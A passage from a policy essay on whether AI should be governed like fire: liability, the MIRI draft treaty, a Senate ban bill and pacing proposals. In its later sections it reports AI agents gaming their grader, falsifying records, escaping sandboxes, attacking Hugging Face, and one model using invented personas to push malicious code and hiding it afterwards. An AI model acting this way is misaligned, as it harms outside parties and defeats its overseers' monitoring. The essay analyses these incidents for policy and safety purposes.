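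Regulation doesn't explain all of this. Smoke alarms became cheap, and fewer people smoke. People also use much less open fire at home, because central heating replaced coal fires and electric lamps replaced candles and gaslight. Much of the burning now happens inside boilers and power stations designed to contain it. So people kept fire, but they did so partly by removing open flames from ordinary rooms.

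### What the same approach would mean for AI

Supporters of the view most often want to copy this history's use of liability. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that the law should judge AI systems by what they do in the world. He points out that nobody can test a model in advance with tools that don't exist yet. He would keep some testing before release as a baseline and put most of the effort into independent, continuous checks on systems in use. Whatever is illegal for a human would be illegal for an AI system, and regulation would go no further. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

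Stoica's comparison with people is only partly right. The law leaves ordinary people free because one person without special equipment can do only limited damage. It is stricter with people who want access to unusually dangerous things. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875, for example, required explosives manufacturers to get a license even if they had never caused an accident. If frontier models give their users unusual power to do harm, they are more like explosives than like ordinary people.

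Liability does have an advantage over criminal penalties because it can apply when nobody meant any harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental AI agent had broken out of a controlled test and hacked into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tegmark told Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that the agent had spent four and a half days trying to complete a task before it found this way to do it. OpenAI was more like the medieval householder whose fire had spread next door than like an arsonist, and a law that made it pay for the damage would give it a reason to contain its agents better.

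The threat of having to pay damages weakens as the possible harm grows. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would cost ten trillion dollars deters it little more than one that would merely bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance could help by making the company pay for the risk in advance. But insurers have no record of the worst things AI might do comparable to the many small fires in London that Barbon could use to set his prices.

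Andreessen relies mainly on penalties for misuse. He observes that hacking, theft, terrorism and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that legislators can ban any harmful use that is found to be still legal. Penalties are probably enough for most fraud and theft, where the police can catch some offenders and the victims can recover. They are much less reassuring for biological weapons, because a person who releases a plague may not care about prison, and convicting that person would not undo the deaths.

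That is also an argument for limiting access, as the law limits who may handle explosives. A company can check who its customers are before it lets them use a model for sensitive work in biology or computer security, but only while the model stays on its own computers. Once it releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and try to remove its safeguards. Modi wants developers to share their code openly so that millions of young people can help make it safer. People who compare AI to fire can therefore still disagree about who should have access to it.

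Defense is the closest counterpart to the fire brigade. Andreessen would use AI against hackers, terrorists and biological attacks, and would counter fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people confirm that a recording is real. The history of London's brigades suggests that governments should pay for some of this defense, since malicious software can spread from an unprotected company to a protected one. Hassabis's proposed standards body would test models, much as Merrill's laboratory tested electrical equipment. The AI industry would probably provide most of its money. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis is concerned with more than misuse, since the tests would also check for signs of deception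 by the models themselves.

### What fire codes forbid

Jakulin is wrong to say that society doesn't regulate fire itself. The word "curfew" comes from the Old French for "cover the fire", because medieval authorities ordered people to cover or put out their hearth fires at night. Fire codes also ban particular materials and designs. London banned new thatched roofs after a fire in 1212, and the Act of 1667 largely ended the use of timber fronts. Since 1988 British law has banned the sale of furniture whose foam filling fails a flammability test. After 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise apartment buildings in England. These rules apply even to careful people who would never have started a fire.

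Someone can therefore accept the comparison with fire and still want to prohibit a particular kind of AI. Tegmark does, and his proposals don't contradict his remark about arson. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) describes a talk in which he argued for using "tool AI" to solve practical problems and against building AGI. A year later, in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), he defended a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now! that nobody should be allowed to carry out recursive self-improvement. He also wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug companies and restaurants must.

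The dispute is then about whether superintelligence is more like fire or more like thatch. Londoners could give up thatch fairly easily because tiles also keep out the rain. Tegmark thinks tool AI could similarly replace superintelligence, since he expects it to cure diseases and prevent accidents without the danger of an uncontrollable system. People who use the fire comparison against a ban need to argue that he is wrong about this or that no law could separate tool AI from superintelligence, and fire's benefits to humanity aren't evidence for either claim.

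## The view that superintelligence should be halted or AI slowed

People who want a halt usually agree with Tegmark that most AI is worth keeping and object only to superintelligence. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that the first failure to do so could end humanity, so nobody should build one until we know how to control it. Some people who run AI companies accept much of this argument but would only slow the work down.

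### Why the first failure could be the last

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), begins with how developers make AI models. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the line of code that causes it. A frontier model's behavior instead comes from hundreds of billions of parameters or more that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can identify a goal in those parameters or write one into them. Developers can only reward the behavior they like and hope that the model has learned what they meant.

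Scher and colleagues add that in 2025 developers were still failing at much easier problems. Users could get around a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, although their developers had tried to prevent it.

Engineers in most fields learn from failures like these. After a bridge collapses, they work out why and build the next one differently. But this only works if people survive the failure and are still in charge, and they might not be if a superintelligence had the wrong goal. Testing weaker systems only partly makes up for this, because the behavior of a model that couldn't seize power if it tried is little evidence of how a model that could would behave. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, either, so Scher and colleagues want to set the limit well below the level where they expect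 danger.

The argument doesn't require certainty about disaster. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 percent, and point out that nuclear regulators insist on costly precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The 10 percent is an opinion rather than a measurement, and anyone who thinks the real figure is one in a million can reasonably reject a ban, but someone who thinks it is 1 percent would still have to explain why that is tolerable. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban is usually the wrong way to deal with a dangerous technology, so their case depends on superintelligence being an exception.

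### From a six-month pause to a ban with conditions

The first proposal most people heard of was much milder. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

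No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought alignment might take decades and wanted a halt with no end date.

This history is weak evidence against halts in general, because the signers had no power over the labs and each lab could see that its rivals were still training. A better criticism is that the signers proposed six months without giving any reason to think that anyone would know how to control stronger systems by September 2023.

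AI companies promised to stop later under certain conditions, rather than immediately. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back their release, if the models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

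In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its tens of thousands of signers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By March 2026 a draft US Senate bill to halt construction of new AI data centers had quoted the statement (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026).

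The 2023 letter would have temporarily stopped the development of every model stronger than GPT-4. The 2025 statement would let developers keep making stronger models up to some undefined line, then hold them there until both conditions were met. Even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would stay illegal if the public didn't want it. The signers don't say how broad a consensus must be or who would declare one, but a law would have to. Companies with much to gain might declare a consensus too early, or a few stubborn scientists might block one indefinitely.

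### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar drafted such a law in September 2026, with the permanent ban and temporary pause described earlier. Once the new federal department had written its safety rules, developers would have to show it their plans before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the work it still allows will lead to medical breakthroughs.

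The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. This clause could affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence itself. Amodei says that models in 2023 weren't capable of significant deception, but that this has completely changed. If a court read "deceive humans" broadly, it might find that the ban covers models already on sale.

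Companies that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company by court order. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, which is the reason for the ban, the department might not be able to destroy one. The bill would therefore have to work almost entirely by preventing anyone from building one.

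Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said he was speaking for himself and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, which improves its prospects for 2027, though many of them may prefer something milder.

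Even some critics of the industry withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but said "a more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later, his organization asked a court for something at least as drastic as what the sponsors had proposed.

### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the Alliance and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They object to practices including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's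 *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its case from AI companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI catastrophe. If Anthropic is right, compulsory insurance, which works well for house fires, can't make a company pay in advance for the worst risks of AI.

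To show that some harm has already happened, the plaintiffs list incidents in which AI agents acted without instructions. Agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

An executive's gloomy forecast doesn't prove that a product is unlawful. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, because California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. By mid-November no court had ruled on the new case. If the nonprofits win, the order will bind only five companies, and other developers will be free to continue.

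Other plaintiffs have asked for less, seeking orders that would let OpenAI continue developing models if it met a condition. Florida wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

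### A draft treaty

A law or court order in one country doesn't stop developers elsewhere, so in November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement meant for every country, with fifteen articles.

In Article I the parties promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability before the system exists, so the agreement relies on limits that inspectors can measure, and it would treat any unauthorized breach of the limits on training as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. A technical body below the Council would run inspections. Its head could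 change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Article IV sets the compute thresholds. Anyone could train a model using up to 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods from an approved list. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, though the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

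These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit they propose. People could keep using those models but couldn't spend more than 10^23 further operations on improving them.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. They could keep their chips and run existing models on them. The drafters chose 16 to match the compute thresholds, since 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data center with 100,000 H100s takes less than three hours to perform 10^24. Monitors would track each new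 chip from the factory to its site and check what the owner used it for. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to turn it off.

Scher and colleagues call Article VIII's restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think the agreement would fail without them. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 operations would match a present-day run of 10^26. The article would therefore restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.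 In 2000, Joy similarly proposed limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Article IX would let officials check on the research limits by interviewing scientists, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this practical. Article X would protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and require a country to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. Article XI would give a government accused of cheating five days to explain itself.

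Article XII, the harshest provision, would allow sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. The drafters argue that governments would consider such actions anyway, and that writing them down makes it possible to limit them. Each action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop.

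Under Articles XIII and XIV, the technical body could test new models and the Council could amend the text, with a review every three years. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues describe one six-stage way to reach all this. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. During the fifth, researchers would work on alignment while governments prepared for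 problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the sixth, the world would build superintelligence.

The MIRI plan is a moratorium that might last for decades, while the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence is permanent. The MIRI drafters suggest ending the moratorium after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully and agree on which methods work, and after governments have set up strong protections against misuse and a single project that the whole world can monitor. They admit that leaders might have to end it sooner if they came to fear a secret project more than an open one.

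Kurzweil's objection that a ban requires totalitarian powers applies to parts of this draft, especially the monitoring of scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. This is a good reason to prefer their plan to a race, but it does not protect citizens if the two governments with vetoes abuse their powers.

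The draft is also dated. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of 2025 weren't good enough to speed up AI research much, so they focused on controlling training and would let people run existing models under supervision. By late 2026, AI models were doing a substantial part of that research. Scher and colleagues had warned that waiting this long would make it necessary to control how people run models too, which would require more invasive inspections.

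### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One is recursive self-improvement, which he considers the main cause of the faster progress since the summer of 2026. He fears it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and he says companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

He writes that the process is starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. He heads a frontier company and can see internal records that outsiders can't, so readers have to take part of this claim on trust.

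Amodei's other reason is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. More than a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, which quotes one agent as writing "We should obey collective". In Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgment, but people who doubt that superintelligence is near could still accept it, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

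His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order.

1. Each frontier company takes in a team of the embedded evaluators described earlier. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
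2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law is generally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others are keeping it.

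Amodei states that none of this would halt training or technical progress. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, and compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of the time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### What other executives said, and what companies have done

Several heads of AI companies had already said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and in February Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Musk had said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects these remarks. The speakers gave up nothing by making them, since each could keep going as long as somebody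 else did. But if the executives were sincere, an enforceable agreement might give them something they already want.

Altman went a little further in September 2026, when he told OpenAI's staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month he joined the public calls for a slowdown and warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems.

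OpenAI had already paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning on its newest models and lasted two weeks, Liu wrote in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI then resumed some of the training but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that this takes about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

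Two weeks later, Sanders's office claimed that no company had taken meaningful steps to honor its promises to stop. That was too harsh on OpenAI, but outsiders had reason for doubt. Liu reports that some online commenters suspected marketing, while others wondered whether companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent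 in completing tasks, which is useful to customers but also makes an agent more likely to look for ways around a restriction. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run to January 2027.

Anthropic has also committed to the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for its rivals. In September it promised to bring in outside evaluators, and Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible one. Anthropic wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

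A voluntary promise of this kind binds no other company, and Anthropic could withdraw it if the evaluators became inconvenient.

### Where the two camps disagree

Advocates of a ban object that slowing AI still leads to superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is four years away at the current pace and alignment needs another seven years of work. If AI development slows by half but alignment research doesn't, superintelligence arrives in eight years, after the alignment work is finished. If alignment needs twenty-five years, halving the pace only postpones the disaster. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough, and since nobody knows how hard the problem is, they want an agreement that can last as long as necessary.

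They also disagree about who will do the safety work. Some AI companies hope that their models will soon automate much of alignment research, in which case even a short delay could help a great deal. Scher and colleagues reply that a model weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and that people may be unable to trust the answers of one that can. Researchers can check some answers without trusting the model, as they would check a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to check a prediction about how a new kind of system will behave once it has real power.

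Advocates of pacing object that a full halt gives up too much. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people in that position, a delay of decades has the same effect as a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful abilities, although it would let people keep today's models and develop new ones for particular purposes.

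Pacing's advocates also say that no one could get governments to agree to a full halt. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign their draft, and they expect this to change only if leaders come to believe in the danger. But Amodei's third step also requires some of the same governments to cooperate. They may be more willing because it requires less of them, but they would still need a way to verify that the others were complying.

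The two camps might differ little in practice if companies took Amodei's conditions literally. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outside evaluators confirm that it is. If the evaluators could never confirm this, a company that kept to those terms would never move on to the next model, and pacing would become a halt. Much therefore depends on what happens when the evaluators are unsure. Amodei describes their job as checking and reporting, which leaves the decision to the company. Under MIRI's draft, an inspector from either the United States or China could refuse to let a large training run begin.

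## Whether the danger lies in misuse or in the technology itself

People could keep using fire despite its dangers partly because it has no aims and because, after most accidents, the survivors can rebuild and be more careful. The comparison supports a policy of preventing only misuse to the extent that AI shares these properties. Until recently, the debate over whether it does rested largely on theory. Then in July 2026, in two separate tests, AI agents attacked people and organizations that nobody had told them to attack, and investigators have since published detailed accounts.

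### Two attacks that nobody ordered

The larger attack was on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It started tens of thousands of agents, intended each one to work alone, and told them to use a specific flaw in each target program. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken that way.

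Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program they expected to grade them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the grading worked. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

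According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took some private data and passwords from Hugging Face, and some of them went on to seize control of a group of OpenAI's research machines. OpenAI describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents gained nothing by them, since most already had the right answer from an earlier shortcut and the real grading program never checked how they had found it.

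The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident later the same month. It ran seven models through a hacking exercise on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 occasions, across ten runs, when an agent acted against people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed.

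### Whether humans were to blame

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the headlines about rogue machines were misleading. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack. She adds that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products sound powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) warns that such self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong remedies.

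Others object to how people describe the agents. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth with approval. Seth criticized a popular retelling in which the agents founded secret "civilizations", though he agreed that they did "unexpectedly bad things". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation for the swarm "relatively mundane".

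The facts give the sceptics considerable support. OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and didn't tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The damage was small in both cases, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

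Serious cases may also be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed exercise to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the behavior wasn't rare under AISI's conditions, where Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

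Even if the sceptics are right about the causes, nobody misused the technology. A law against hacking with AI wouldn't have made OpenAI's staff more careful. Khlaaf is in effect asking for safety rules, much like a fire code.

Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Perrow called these failures normal, but he still wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents could be so terrible.

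### How far AI resembles fire

Fire spreads wherever there is fuel and air, but it doesn't adjust to the people fighting it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, tried another approach when one failed, divided up the work, and looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all apparently small trials of the technique.

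Defenders of the comparison to fire can answer that people supplied the aim. The agents were told to break into software, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of their cheating habits. So the incident is not evidence that AI models develop wishes on their own. But OpenAI wanted the tasks solved by a particular method, and the agents pursued a passing grade by any method they could find. Whether the agents had their own aim or a distorted version of OpenAI's makes little difference to Hugging Face.

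Fire is also easy to make with dry wood and a spark, so a government that banned it would have to watch every household. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips from a few suppliers. We can therefore infer very little about a ban on training such models from the absurdity of banning fire. The defenders' best reply is that the difference won't last. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, copying them takes almost no effort. This reply is stronger for today's models than for superintelligence, because nobody can copy a superintelligence until somebody has trained one.

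People cooked and kept warm with fire for hundreds of thousands of years before Antoine Lavoisier worked out what burning is, in the 1770s. Defenders can therefore say that people don't need to understand a technology to use it safely. But they do need it to behave consistently, and the AISI incident led to an unsettling experiment on this point.

On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so that it can continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to sixteen pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone. After about four additions,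 it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked every time even after all sixteen.

The model's reasons were often bad. It concluded, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a kind of motivated reasoning. They found the same gap between answers and conduct, usually smaller, in five of the six other models they compared. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

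A match burns the same way whether or not a fire inspector is in the room.

Defenders can find some comfort in the same experiment. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials. Plain instructions, which AISI hadn't given, therefore prevented most of the attacks. The remaining failure rate would be acceptable for many products, but it is high for a system that could do serious damage.

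The remaining difference between AI and fire is that tools for defending against AI can also help attackers. An extinguisher is no use to an arsonist, but a model that finds flaws in software helps whichever side has it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, regards this as the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software less secure. People who compare AI to fire would respond by giving defenders better tools, and Nvidia has launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open ones. This could work well for software, because its owners can install a repair quickly, but it would work less well against an engineered disease, because making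 and distributing a vaccine takes months.

Investigating an AI attack differs from investigating a fire because the investigators also depend on AI. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. Agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack, and the three investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

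### The extinguisher argument

Tegmark's remark about the fire extinguisher is part of a larger argument he made to VentureBeat in 2018, that the growing power of technology is in a race with the wisdom with which people manage it. People won that race with fire by learning from their mistakes, but he doesn't want them to rely on this method for nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. Nobody would choose to learn from an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

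A little arithmetic shows why the method works for some technologies and not others. Suppose people need *k* serious accidents before they know how to manage a technology, and each accident has a chance *q* of being one from which humanity never recovers. The chance of surviving the lessons is

(1 − *q*)^*k*.

For fire, *q* is practically zero, so people could lose any number of towns and still go on to develop building codes. If *q* is 1 percent and people need ten accidents to learn how to manage a technology, they have a 90 percent chance of making it through all ten. If *q* is 10 percent, the chance drops to 35 percent. A government that waits for harm and then punishes the culprit or repairs the damage relies on *q* being close to zero.

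This turns the fire comparison into an argument for acting beforehand. If people learned to live with fire through its accidents, they need another way to learn about a technology whose accidents they might not survive. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to argue that *q* is tiny for superintelligence, and the history of fire can't show that.

Acting beforehand needn't mean a ban. Tegmark's model in the interview was NASA, which worked through everything that could go wrong before it launched Apollo 11. He called this safety engineering. The example is less clear-cut than he made it sound, because NASA also learned from a disaster. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test, and engineers then redesigned the hatch and changed the air in the cabin at launch.

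Supporters of the fire view can build on this by arguing that people may be able to learn enough from small accidents to prevent large ones. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It has since isolated its tests more strictly and spent more computing power monitoring what its models write as they reason. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access.

The record of learning so far is uneven, however. Agents left the first message on OpenAI's systems on May 12. In early July, while repairing an outage the agents had caused, the company erased their message board without realizing its importance. It then restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. The attack on Hugging Face slowed partly because many of the agents, including the main organizers, stopped running early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably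 killed them, so the shutdown seems not to have been planned. Two months later OpenAI paused its training again because agents had entered government websites.

Small accidents may also mislead us about superintelligence because, as MIRI's researchers argue, the behavior of a model too weak to seize power can't show what a stronger one would do. The July incidents are probably a good guide to the next generation of agents but a poor one to far more capable systems.

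### People who do mean harm

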